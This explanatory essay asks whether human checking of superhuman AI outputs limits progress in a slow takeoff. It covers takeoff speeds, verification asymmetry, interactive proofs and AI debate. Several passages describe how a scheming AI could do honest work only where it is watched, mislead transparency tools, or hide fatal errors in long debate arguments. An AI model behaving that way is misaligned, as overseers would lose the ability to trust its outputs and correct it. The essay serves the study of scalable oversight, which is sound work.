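# Whether human verification of superhuman AI outputs becomes a bottleneck in a slow takeoff

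## What the question asks

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He released roughly 17 million lines of code, which no human could digest, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Proof-checking software accepted the code within a day, but the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that no human yet fully understands the proof.

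The verification bottleneck is the hypothesis that people's capacity to check AI outputs will limit how fast anyone can use them, and so how fast AI itself advances. Verification means establishing that an output is correct or fit for its purpose, by any means and whoever does it. Generation means producing the output. An output is superhuman if no human expert could have produced it in a comparable time, or at all. The question is whether slow human checking will slow the use and development of AI if AI systems come to generate superhuman proofs, forecasts, code, research and plans. People might instead stop checking, or hand the checking to machines, so the question also covers what would happen to their oversight if they did.

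### Slow takeoff, fast takeoff and intelligence explosion

Takeoff usually means the period in which AI goes from having a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one. Writers on AI risk disagree about how long it would last and what counts as slow. According to Kokotajlo's summary for the research organisation AI Impacts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) defined a slow takeoff as lasting decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano contrasted a breakthrough within a small group (fast) with a continuous acceleration across the economy or a large firm (slow). He proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year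 doubling.

A "slow" takeoff is slow only in relative terms. Doubling world output in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, compared with the recent rate of about 3 per cent, and Bostrom's scale would probably class such a takeoff as moderate. A faster takeoff would still be very unusual by historical standards. Kokotajlo searched estimates of world output back to 10,000 BC for periods in which output doubled in some number of years without having first doubled over a period four times as long. He found two apparent cases, both before 3000 BC, and the records for the older one are sparse. Eliezer Yudkowsky nevertheless defended fast takeoff in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), where he expected growth to stay near 5 per cent a year until AI abruptly killed everyone.

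A takeoff that is slow by Christiano's definition may still not feel gradual. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* assumes that AI labour substitutes perfectly for human labour, so that total output is the sum of the two, and that AI output triples every year. If human output is one unit, the economy first doubles within a year when AI output rises from one unit to three, taking the total from two to four. AI output was 33 per cent of human output one year before parity and a little over 1 per cent four years before. Over those four years the total grew from about 1.01 units to 2, and ordinary growth in human output carries it past a full doubling. The takeoff therefore counts as slow, even though AI went from almost nothing to half the economy in four years. Reviewers who could read all the AI output at the start of that period, and who gained no extra hours, could read only about one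 part in eighty by the end.

An intelligence explosion is a narrower idea, which Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) define in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* as an AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. AI systems take over more of the research that improves AI, the improved systems amount to a larger and faster research workforce, and that workforce builds better systems in turn. At ten times the present pace, a year's progress would take about five weeks. Chan and colleagues list several frictions that could slow this loop: diminishing returns, limits on computing power and data, slow processes such as long training runs, and tasks that resist automation. If human checking belongs on this list, it is one of the tasks that resist automation. Chan and colleagues concede that nobody has good data on which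 tasks will be hard to automate or how much they would slow progress.

A slow takeoff could well include an intelligence explosion. Christiano's test for slow takeoff is based on world economic output, and AI research could speed up a great deal before much of the effect appeared in growth figures.

The question about checking matters most in a slow takeoff. If the transition takes days, there is hardly a review process to slow it down. If it takes years, people have time to build tests, train reviewers and learn from mistakes, and they can get help from systems stronger than today's but weaker than the strongest still to come. These intermediate systems change what people have to be able to check. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith points out that the useful target for automating alignment research (research into making AI systems behave as intended) is work at the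 level of the best human experts, which seems substantially easier to judge than the work of a far superhuman system. He also expects commercial help, because companies that want to automate biology or product design need reliable evaluation too and so have reason to pay for better methods. He worries that AI companies might automate AI research first and turn to the other sciences too late for the methods to be of use.

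### Too much to check, and too hard to check

Human checking can fall behind AI output for two reasons. Under a throughput limit, people could check any single output, but there are too many to check them all. A teacher who can mark thirty essays over a weekend cannot mark three thousand. Under a competence limit, people cannot tell whether an output is right, however long they take. A car owner, for example, may be unable to judge a mechanic's explanation of why the gearbox needs replacing.

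The throughput limit arises because generation is easier to scale up than verification. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) argues that a better generator lets one person produce many more plausible scientific papers for very little extra money. Somebody still has to apply a better method of verification to each paper in turn, and checking a complicated claim is harder to divide among many people than producing a plausible one. The problem may have been slow to appear because the first AI products to spread widely were chat, images and short pieces of code, which a person can check in seconds, as *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) observes. When an AI agent works alone for days on a consequential task, the result takes far longer to check.

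More staff would help the teacher, but not the car owner if the new staff knew as little about gearboxes as she does. In Carlsmith's purer example of her problem, a giant team of average online crowd workers seems badly placed to evaluate a new piece of string theory, even with the job broken into small parts and AI systems debating the relevant considerations for them. He suspects that human string theorists could be just as badly placed to evaluate superhuman string theory.

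Unlike the car owner, who knows that she does not know, a checker can be wrong without realising it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, discusses "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically wrong. On such a task, the checker reaches a verdict instead of getting stuck and asking for help, and her verdicts are wrong in the same direction each time. Nobody notices the errors, so checking appears to be keeping up.

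The two limits can also make each other worse. If only twenty people in the world can follow a certain kind of argument, everyone else faces a competence limit and those twenty face a throughput limit. The twenty will also need successors, and Catalini and colleagues argue that people become experts by doing routine junior work, so automating that work reduces the future supply of people able to check anything difficult. They call this the "Missing Junior Loop". If they are right, a long transition gives people time to build better checks, but expertise may decline over the same years.

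### Waiting, skipping and delegating

When more work arrives than people can check, an organisation can hold the excess back, let it through unchecked, or have a machine check it. It may well do all three at once, for example holding back a change to its payment system while letting a change to its website through unread.

A bottleneck, in the strict sense, is the step whose capacity sets the pace of the whole process. Verification is a bottleneck only if AI outputs have to wait for it, in which case generating outputs faster only lengthens the queue. Catalini and colleagues make the strongest version of the economic claim. They argue that once AI systems can do most measurable work, the binding constraint on growth is "human verification bandwidth", and society cannot get more value from AI than people can verify.

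However, they do not expect everyone to wait. Firms still face competitive pressure to deploy when verification is expensive, and a firm that skips it keeps the gains while much of the risk falls on others. Unverified deployment can therefore be rational for each firm and bad for the economy as a whole. Measured output rises while hidden faults accumulate, and the figures include work that isn't what anyone wanted. Some of those faults will later cause breakdowns that need repair, so skipping verification may also cause delays, but these come after the damage and are not a deliberate precaution.

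Carlsmith describes a middle course between waiting for human checks and skipping them, in which automated research runs continuously while people evaluate the results as they appear and step in only when they find a problem. Human checking then does not set the pace, at least while things go well. Whether this is good enough depends on the consequences of finding a flaw late. Researchers can try again after a flawed idea ruins a training run, as Carlsmith says. They may not get a second attempt if the flaw is in a safety case, the argument meant to establish that a system will not cause a catastrophe.

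Delegated checking means using AI systems, rather than people, to verify the outputs of AI systems. It is the only one of these responses in which checking can grow as fast as generation. The software that accepted the Riemann proof is also a machine, but it is a conventional program that applies fixed rules of logic, so it raises fewer doubts than one AI model's opinion of another's work. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes and criticises the most ambitious version of delegated checking, a plan for AI safety research. Researchers would first confirm that their AI agents are not scheming, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. They would then use those agents to build the safety case for each successive generation of agents, automating more of the work each time. Once the agents outperformed humans at every relevant task, the researchers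 would hand over primary responsibility to them.

Catalini and colleagues object that an AI system and its AI auditor tend to share assumptions. The auditor is therefore likely to miss the system's errors, and its second opinion adds confidence without adding much evidence. Chan and colleagues call reliable oversight by AI systems an unsolved challenge. They add that as humans do less of the research, they may lose the opportunity to notice problems and the expertise to fix them. People who later wanted to resume checking might be unable to.

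If people skip verification or delegate it, something else, such as computing power or money, sets the pace of progress. Verification then matters for safety because it affects how many errors get through, how serious they are, and whether anyone can still find out about them.

### Checking the output, the process or the source

Someone can gain assurance about a piece of work by examining either the work itself or the process that produced it. Carlsmith gives the example of a string theory textbook. Output-focused evaluation means reading the book and trying to follow its claims. Process-focused evaluation means considering how the book was produced, including its peer review and the reputation of the professors who wrote it.

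Examining the process behind a piece of work means finding out who reviewed it, what tests it went through, and what its makers stood to gain. Someone who relies on reputation instead accepts the work based on who made it, usually because their earlier work turned out well, without investigating the present case. Most patients take a prescription on that basis. Relying on reputation takes little effort, and it works as long as the new case resembles the old ones and the source has no reason to behave differently this time.

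In practice people mix these kinds of evidence, often without noticing. Carlsmith imagines a police investigator who believes a suspect, Bob, partly because his alibi is detailed and consistent, and partly because a man like Bob could hardly invent so much detail without a slip. If Bob were a superintelligence, he could invent it easily, and the same story would be weak evidence. Similarly, a code reviewer may be good enough to catch honest mistakes but still miss a bug that the programmer took care to hide, so her confidence in the code rests partly on her confidence in the programmer. She usually has grounds for that confidence when the programmer is a human colleague, but she may not when it is an AI system, and then she has to rely more on inspecting the output.

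Process checks are attractive because they could ease both limits. One sound finding about how a system behaves applies to many of its outputs, and people can use it without understanding those outputs. Carlsmith describes two ways of getting such findings. The first is to study how an AI system generalises. If people can mark physics problems of difficulty one and two but not three, they can train the system on level one, test it on level two, and take the result as evidence about level three. The second is to use transparency tools to examine a system's internal workings for signs of what it is trying to do. Scheming could defeat either method. A scheming system could do honest work only on the problems people can mark, and one that could manipulate its own internal states might also mislead researchers who use transparency tools.

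Several kinds of evidence bear on this question. Complexity theorists, who study mathematically how hard problems are, can prove that some answers take little computation to check no matter who supplies them, but only if the problem is stated exactly. Through conceptual argument, researchers can identify where human judgement would fail, but not how often. Economists model how much one slow step holds back everything else, given assumptions about what can replace it. Experiments with weaker judges measure how well checking works across the ability gaps that researchers can create today. Observation of mathematics, forecasting, software and AI companies shows what people do when they have more to check than they can manage.

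## Answers that are cheap to check, and answers that are not

Factoring a whole number, which means finding smaller whole numbers that multiply to give it, is the textbook example of a task that is hard to do but easy to check. Someone who divides 8051 by each prime number in turn (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) won't find a factor until the twenty-third attempt, with 83. Checking the answer, 83 × 97, takes one multiplication.

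A quicker way to factor 8051 is to write it as 8100 − 49, or 90² − 7². Since a² − b² equals (a − b) × (a + b), the factors are 90 − 7 and 90 + 7. The person checking doesn't need to know which method the solver used, because even a lucky guess would pass the same test and be just as correct.

### A 270-digit example

In 1991, RSA Security published a list of very large numbers, each the product of two secret primes, and challenged the public to factor them. The RSA encryption system, which protects banking and much other internet traffic, relies on that task being difficult. The latest record is RSA-896, which is 896 binary digits (bits) long. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives its 270 decimal digits and the two 135-digit factors Weis found with Claude on 19 September. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that Weis is a researcher at Anthropic and used idle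 graphics processors (GPUs), chips that carry out many calculations at once.

Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, set the previous record by factoring the 260-digit RSA-260. The computation took about 4,900 GPU-days, worth roughly $414,000, according to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*. A single GPU would have needed more than 13 years, but Lu used enough of them to finish the main computation in about two weeks. He used the general number field sieve, which, like the trick with 90² and 7², looks for two squares whose difference is a multiple of the target number. His computers collected 13.85 billion numerical relations, then solved a system of equations with about 656 million rows to work out which relations to combine.

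Checking the factorization of RSA-896 takes one multiplication. Multiplying two 135-digit numbers by the method taught in school requires 135 × 135 = 18,225 single-digit multiplications, which a laptop finishes in far less than a thousandth of a second. A person doing one per second would need about five hours, plus time for the additions. Readers can check the last three digits themselves. The two factors end in 919 and 489, whose product is 449,391, and RSA-896 ends in 391.

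The checker doesn't need to trust the solver either. Lu first announced his result by posting a 130-digit number and the words "divides RSA-260", and his only explanation was a joke about pencil and paper. Anyone could confirm the factor by doing the division, without knowing how Lu had found it. In Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*, the reporter presumed that Lu had tried primes at random, seemingly without AI. Random guessing could never have worked, because there are about 3 × 10¹²⁷ primes of that length. In a technical account six days after he posted the factors, Lu explained that he had used the sieve, with help from AI coding agents.

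Factors can be checked so quickly that faster factoring doesn't create a backlog. Schneier (2020) reported in *RSA-250 Factored* that factoring the 250-digit number RSA-250 took about 2,700 core-years (years of work by one processor core) on tens of thousands of machines. Six years later, Lu estimated that his method of sieving, the stage that takes the most computation, needed about a tenth as much as the best publicly known methods. Even if factors arrived a million times as fast, an ordinary computer could still check each one on arrival.

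A correct factorisation shows very little beyond the fact that the answer is right. It doesn't show which other numbers the solver could factor. Cook estimates in *New RSA number factored* that breaking a 2048-bit key, the minimum size that experts now recommend, would take roughly ten billion times as much effort as factoring RSA-260. The factorisation also doesn't show whether anyone should trust the solver's other work, which requires a different kind of evidence.

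### P, NP and certificates

Complexity theorists measure the difficulty of a problem by how fast the number of steps needed to solve it grows with the length of the input, n. They treat polynomial growth, such as n² or n³, as manageable and exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ, as unmanageable. For an input of length 100, n² is 10,000 and 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a certificate, a short piece of evidence that lets a checker confirm the answer quickly. More exactly, a problem is in NP if there is a polynomial-time checking procedure V such that, for every input x:

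the answer for x is "yes" if and only if there is a certificate w, of length at most polynomial in the length of x, for which V(x, w) accepts.

The "only if" makes trust unnecessary, because when the true answer is "no", V rejects every certificate, however clever or dishonest its author. Factoring fits the definition when posed as a yes-or-no question, such as "Does 8051 have a factor between 2 and 90?" The number 83 is a certificate for "yes", and V can check it with a single division.

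Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker who can solve the problem quickly can ignore the certificate and work out the answer herself. Most complexity theorists believe the reverse is false, so that P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both announced proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a related algebraic conjecture that would leave P ≠ NP open even if proved. Mathematicians had still not verified the proofs in early December, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies*.

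If P ≠ NP, then checking is easier than finding for some problems, in the sense that an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, but no algorithm can decide in polynomial time, for every input, whether a solution exists. These include the hardest problems in NP, such as creating a large school timetable without clashes. The same limit applies to AI systems, because they also run algorithms.

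P ≠ NP is a narrower claim than the slogan suggests. It concerns the worst inputs, so a typical timetable may be easy to find. It also describes how running time grows with input size, so a polynomial algorithm may still be too slow to use. Factoring could be in P even if P ≠ NP, because nobody has shown that it is among the hardest problems in NP. A new algorithm might therefore make factors easy to find, but we could still catch wrong ones by multiplying them.

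### Where the asymmetry ends

It is usually much easier to prove that something exists than to prove that it doesn't. Suppose a delivery driver has to make a round trip through 20 towns. Someone who claims that there is a route shorter than 500 kilometres can prove it by producing the route. A list of failed attempts doesn't prove that there is no such route, because there are about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible round trips. For large problems of this kind, nobody knows a general way to write a short, quickly checkable proof that no such route exists, and most theorists suspect that there isn't one.

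Rumours about factoring in November 2026 had a similar structure. *OpenAI и Anthropic заподозрили во взломе RSA* (2026) recounts that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote in a blog comment that he had repeatedly heard that OpenAI or Anthropic had a polynomial-time factoring algorithm. He later struck the comment out and asked people not to cite it as confirmation. A company with a practical algorithm could prove it within seconds, without revealing its method, by publishing the factors of RSA-2048, a challenge number that nobody is known to have factored. There is nothing comparable a company could publish to prove that it lacks such an algorithm. According to Tom's Hardware, the alarm eased when Anthropic released a paper unrelated to RSA, but that paper could not show that no such algorithm existed.

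Some claims that something does not exist do have short proofs that are easy to check. For example, to show that 8051 has no factor between 2 and 80, one can write it as 83 × 97 and confirm with a quick test that both numbers are prime. Every factor of 8051 other than 1 must then be a multiple of 83 or 97. The difficulty of checking such claims depends on the problem, and an ingenious argument sometimes removes it.

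Claims about all inputs raise the same difficulty. A single wrong answer refutes the claim that a program is always right, but testing can prove the claim only by covering every input. A program that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, and a computer that tested a billion a second would need around 10²² years to try them all. A mathematical proof can cover every input at once, if someone can find one. Claims about strategy are even harder to check. To show that White can force a win from a chess position, one must find a good move for White against every reply by Black, then another against every reply to that, and so on. Interactive proofs, in which a checker with little computing power questions a powerful prover, make it feasible to check some of these claims.

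Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will halt, meaning that it eventually stops running. Suppose someone had such a program, H. She could then write another program, D, which takes a program's code as its input and uses H to check whether that program would halt when run on its own code. If H answers "halts", D runs for ever, and if H answers "runs for ever", D halts. When she runs D on its own code, H's answer about D is wrong either way, so H cannot exist. Some cases are still easy to settle, since a program with no loops or recursive calls will always halt.

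### Sending back what is hard to check

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth used the halting problem to argue that verification is not easier than generation in general. It is trivial to write a program that halts, such as one that prints a word and stops, but no method can verify for every program whether it halts. Similarly, anyone can multiply two large primes to produce a number with exactly two prime factors, but as far as anyone knows, someone who sees only the product has to factor it to confirm that it has exactly two.

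A commenter on Wentworth's post replied that a buyer doesn't have to judge every possible product. If she asks for a program that halts and receives one she can't follow, she can reject it and ask for another. The commenter compared this to ordering a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Checking a pile that exceeds six inches by a hair's breadth would take precise instruments and a definition of "tall", but the buyer can ask for a bigger pile. She can likewise ask whoever multiplied the two primes to provide them as a certificate. Another commenter pointed out that for any fixed yes-or-no problem, checking never has to be harder than solving, because the checker can run the solver's own algorithm. Wentworth's example compares two different tasks, making one convenient program and judging all programs.

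This is a good answer when the supplier is honest or merely careless. A supplier who wants to deceive the buyer is a bigger problem, because she can only send back work she doubts, and he will look for something that is wrong but seems plainly right to her. Others in the discussion argued that other AI systems could help her. A security hole in a program is hard to find but usually easy to confirm once somebody points to it, so these systems could look for holes and show her what they find. But she still would not know whether they had found them all. Some flaws may also be too subtle for people to confirm even after an explanation. People would tend not to recognise examples of such flaws, so the shortage of known examples is weak evidence that they are rare.

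A buyer who sends back work she can't check has to do without it or wait for a version she can follow. Sometimes the loss is small. Many websites, for example, don't let users post raw HTML, the code that makes up web pages, because harmful code is hard to spot in it. They accept a simpler notation that leaves less room for harm. An AI company would probably find it harder to turn down a training method that nobody understood but that seemed to make its models much better. If it did turn the method down, or insisted on a version that people could follow, human checking would be a bottleneck in the strict sense.

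### Verifier's law

How easily answers can be checked also affects which tasks AI systems learn to do. In reinforcement learning, a system makes many attempts at a task and training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well, so a method of checking answers can also be used for training. Jason Wei's "verifier's law", from *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), is that the easier it is to check solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it.

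Wei lists five conditions that make a task suitable:

- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- A checker can verify any given solution in a few seconds.
- A checker can verify many solutions at the same time.
- The result of the check corresponds closely to the real quality of the solution.
- The checker can rank many solutions to the same problem, and not merely pass or fail them.

He predicts that within a few years AI will solve every solvable problem that meets all five criteria. One of his examples is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of a given size. Google's AlphaEvolve made progress on this puzzle by repeatedly guessing and checking. A computer can measure any proposed arrangement immediately, and a smaller outer hexagon is always a better answer.

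As evidence, Wei observes that most proposed AI benchmarks (standard tests) are easy to verify, and that AI systems have so far solved them. But he also says that a benchmark has to meet the first four conditions to become popular. Researchers have therefore mostly measured progress on tasks that are easy to check, and have few results on hard-to-check tasks for comparison.

Factoring RSA-2048 meets the first four conditions of Wei's law but fails the fifth, because you can't tell how close a wrong divisor was. There is no sign that AI systems can do it. Making factoring software faster meets all five conditions, since every saving in time improves the score, and this was much of what the AI agents contributed to the RSA-260 record. They helped to write and tune the code that ran an existing algorithm on GPUs, and Root.cz reports that Lu did not claim any new mathematical attack. This contrast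 fits Wei's law only if the fifth condition matters a lot. Wei treats that condition as easy to work around by averaging pass-or-fail results over many examples, but averaging doesn't help with a single number that nobody has factored.

If Wei's law is roughly right, AI abilities will be uneven, as he expects, and will grow fastest on the tasks that are easiest to check. Early in a slow takeoff, people would then see AI do best on tasks that are easy to check, and they might conclude that checking will keep up in general. They would have less reason to believe this once AI systems took on tasks that don't meet Wei's conditions.

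### When the specification is as hard as the program

Wei points out that people can make a task easier to verify by doing some of the work in advance. A teacher with an answer key can mark any number of attempts at a mathematics problem, and good test cases do the same for code. This remedies a throughput limit, but somebody has to write the key or the tests and get them right.

Some programs are easy to specify. A program that sorts a list should return the same items in ascending order, and that one sentence covers every possible list. The wording still matters, because a program that always returns an empty list would meet a specification that required only ascending order.

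The specification for a payroll program, by contrast, has to cover every tax band and exemption, and define what happens when someone changes jobs in the middle of a month or repays an advance. A specification complete and exact enough for a machine to check against is close to being a payroll program itself, with similar opportunities for error. Machine checking therefore moves the human work from reading the program to writing the specification. This may still save work if many programs have to meet the same specification, but tax rules change, and a person has to interpret each change.

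A layperson can check a website like Instagram quickly because she is checking much less than its owners need to know. She can see whether her photograph appears, but not whether the site stores her password safely, really deletes her pictures when she asks, or could cope with a hundred million visitors. Wei overlooks this when he writes that building such a site takes a team of engineers years, but that any layperson can quickly verify whether it works.

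Wei accepts that for some tasks checking is as slow as doing the work, or slower. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as computing it, and checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. He also imagines a diet of only bison and broccoli, which anyone can propose in a moment but would take years to test on a general population. More reviewers would speed up checking the essay, but they would not make the effects of the diet appear any sooner.

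Delay can therefore hold up the use of an output even when checking it takes almost no work. A forecast of next month's inflation rate is easy to check, but only once the rate is known. The table compares seven kinds of output by cost, delay and which questions remain open after a successful check. The entries for drugs, policy plans and safety arguments are rough generalisations, since individual cases vary widely.

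| Output | Cost of checking | Delay before anyone knows the answer | What remains unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factorisation | One multiplication | A fraction of a second | Whether the solver could factor other numbers |
| Formal proof, written so that software can check each step | Computing time, but little human effort once the proof is in that form | Seconds for short proofs, up to a day or so for very long ones | Whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intended |
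| Code with tests | Low to run the tests, higher to write good ones | Seconds to hours for the tests, perhaps years for a hidden bug | Inputs that the tests miss, and requirements that nobody wrote down |
| Short-term forecast | Almost nothing once the event has happened | Days to months | Whether the forecaster was skilled or lucky |
| Drug candidate | Very high: laboratory work, then trials on people | Usually years | Rare side effects, and effects that appear after the trials end |
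| Long-range policy plan | High, and no amount of review is decisive | Decades | What would have happened under a different plan |
| Safety argument for an AI system | High: expert review, plus tests of the system | Unknown; a failure can refute it, but a quiet period does not prove it | Dangers that nobody considered, and behaviour that differs outside the tests |

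## Interactive proofs and debate as ways to check a stronger system

A checker reads a certificate without questioning its author. In an interactive proof, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985, a weak checker questions a powerful prover that she does not trust. Because the prover cannot predict her questions, she can test some claims that have no known short certificate.

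### Telling two graphs apart

A graph here is a set of dots with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the dots of one produces the other. You can prove that two graphs are isomorphic by giving the relabelling. No one knows a kind of short proof that exists for every pair of graphs that are not isomorphic. Trying every relabelling quickly becomes impractical, since there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ of them for 20 dots.

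Suppose a prover claims that two graphs, each with six numbered dots, are not isomorphic. In graph A, the lines form a single ring through all six dots. In graph B, they form two separate triangles. Both graphs have six lines, and two lines meet at every dot, so simple counting doesn't tell them apart. One round of the protocol goes like this:

1. The checker secretly tosses a coin to choose A or B.
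2. She renumbers the dots of the chosen graph at random and sends the prover the new list of lines, such as 1–4, 4–2, 2–1, 3–6, 6–5, 5–3.
3. The prover answers "A" or "B".
4. The checker rejects the claim if the answer is wrong.

This list describes two triangles, so the prover answers "B". If the graphs differ, a prover with enough computing power can answer correctly every time. If they are isomorphic, random renumberings of A and B are equally likely to produce any given list. The list therefore contains no information about the coin, and even a prover with unlimited computing power can only guess. A false claim survives one round with probability 1/2, and 20 rounds with probability 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million.

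The checker ends up convinced, but her record of 20 correct answers may not convince a sceptic, who could suspect that she told the prover the coin tosses in advance. Each new sceptic has to question the prover or trust someone who did, whereas anyone can confirm the factors of RSA-896 by multiplying them.

### Interactive proofs in general

In an interactive proof, a checker with polynomial time and access to random numbers questions a prover about a claim. If the claim is true, an honest prover convinces the checker (completeness). If it is false, no prover can convince the checker, except with some small probability (soundness). IP is the class of problems that have such proofs. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes questions about strategy, such as whether the first player can force a win in a board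 game with a limited number of moves. In 1992 Adi Shamir published a proof that IP = PSPACE, so a weak checker can test any PSPACE claim by questioning a prover.

The method relies on algebra. Suppose the prover claims to have summed a formula over all 2¹⁰⁰ ways of setting 100 variables to 0 or 1. The checker can't repeat the sum, so she asks for the total with the first variable, x, left open. Say the true answer is 3x + 2, which gives 2 when x = 0 and 5 when x = 1, for a total of 7. A prover that has claimed a total of 8 must send a different expression, such as 4x + 2, which gives 2 and 6. The checker then picks a random value for x, say 10, and asks the prover to justify its result there. The true value is 32, but the prover's expression gives 42, so the prover has to lie again about the next variable.

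Two different straight lines cross at most once, so if the checker picks at random from a billion values, the chance that a false claim becomes true is at most one in a billion per round, or slightly more for curves that can cross several times. After 100 rounds every variable has a value, and the checker evaluates the formula once herself.

IP = PSPACE requires a precisely stated claim and a prover of unlimited power. The claim has to be precise because the checker must evaluate it as a formula at values like x = 10, although only 0 and 1 meant anything in the original problem. A lawyer can say whether a contract is fair with a certain clause (1) or without it (0), but not how fair it would be with the clause set to 10. Human judgement is a black box, meaning that the checker can use its answers but not its inner workings. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving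 and Piliouras, 2023) points out that IP = PSPACE is false for computations that consult a black box.

The prover needs unlimited computing power because even an honest one may take exponential time to answer the checker's questions. For ordinary polynomial-time computations, theorists have found "doubly efficient" proofs, in which the honest prover also runs in polynomial time and the checker does much less work than running the computation would take. These proofs still require the computation to be specified as an exact program.

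### Two systems arguing before a judge

Debate relies on an opponent, instead of algebra, to expose false claims. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems on a zero-sum game in which two systems answer the same question, possibly with the same answer. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a person decides which system gave the most true, useful information. The proposal depends on the hypothesis that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

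One example is counting primes. There are 25 primes below 100. Suppose one system, the prover, claims there are 26, and another, the critic, disputes this. The prover must give separate counts for the primes below 50 and those from 50 to 99. The two counts must add up to 26, so at least one is wrong. If the prover gives 15 and 11, the critic, which has the true counts of 15 and 10, challenges the upper half. The prover then splits that range, and the critic again chooses a half with a false count. After about seven splits, the prover is left claiming that a single number, such as 93, is prime. The judge only has to check that each pair of counts adds up and that 93 is 3 × 31. For the primes up to 2³⁰⁰, this would take only 300 splits, although there would be about 2 × 10⁹⁰ numbers to test.

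In the general case, let H be a judge that runs in polynomial time and q the question. The prover can win if it has an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever the critic replies (x₁), it has a further statement x₂, and so on, until H accepts:

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

With no statements, the judge has to answer the question herself, which she can do for problems in P. With one statement, the class is NP and x₀ is the certificate. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the class is PSPACE. Irving and colleagues proved that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play gives the right answer. A single prover can also reach PSPACE by using algebra, but splitting a claim into smaller claims still works when the last step is a human judgment.

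The judge doesn't need to read much of the debate either. *Debate is efficient with your time*, a 2026 paper, proves that for every problem in PSPACE, she can decide a question n bits long by inspecting only O(log n) bits of the transcript. Doubling the length of the question therefore adds only a constant number of bits for her to inspect.

Optimal play is a strong assumption. Irving and colleagues describe their complexity results as analogies, and they worry that training could go in circles: both systems learn to be honest, they forget how to expose lies, and one of them goes back to lying. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) cautions against concluding from the PSPACE result that a person could supervise any system able to solve such problems. The result concerns which answers a debate can certify, and the paper argues that theorists should focus on what a system can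 learn.

The theorem also replaces the human judge with an algorithm that never errs. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in a field of mathematics the judge has never studied. The systems narrow their dispute to one inference, which the judge can check by its logical form without knowing what the terms mean. Irving and colleagues expect readers to feel uneasy about this and ask whether a system could slip in a step that looks logical but hides a flaw. People also tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion.

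### Flaws that neither side can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano reported a more basic problem after testing debate on physics questions with human debaters and judges. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Both debaters knew the conclusion was false, but the honest one could only say that each step had a small chance of being wrong. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated argument problem.

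Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a number that no one has factored. A quick test shows that it is not prime, without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater can still argue that it is prime by claiming that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. At least one of those claims is false, but an honest debater who could reliably tell which one is false could also factor the number. Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would defeat debate, since a judge might learn to distrust arguments that depend on factoring. They found the physics arguments much harder to tell from honest ones.

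The dishonest debater doesn't need to know where the error is. He picks a sub-claim that is probably true if his answer is right and about 50 per cent likely to be true if his answer is wrong, and argues that it supports his answer. After doing this many times, he has plenty of substantial claims to build on, some of them probably false.

A judge who checks steps at random will rarely catch a dishonest debater who has hidden an error in a long argument. If one step in 1,000 is wrong, checking ten finds the error 1 per cent of the time. She can't simply reject long arguments, because honest ones can be just as long and just as easy to overturn with a single error. Her spot checks will usually find only correct steps, whether the argument is honest or not.

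This takes away most of what debate seemed to add. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only answers to problems in the class MA, which is roughly NP with a checker who can also toss coins. Debate between realistic systems would then let the judge verify little more than certificates do. Barnes and Christiano also think that experts are often justified in being 90 per cent confident of an answer even when they could not write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step. An expert may trust a concept because it has worked many times before, and an AI system could have learned its concepts in the same way.

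### Writing out the whole argument

In the simplest version of doubly-efficient debate, from Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, the prover writes out every step of a computation, including steps that rely on human judgement. The critic names one step that it believes is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. An honest critic can find any error by going through the full record, which takes about as long as producing it.

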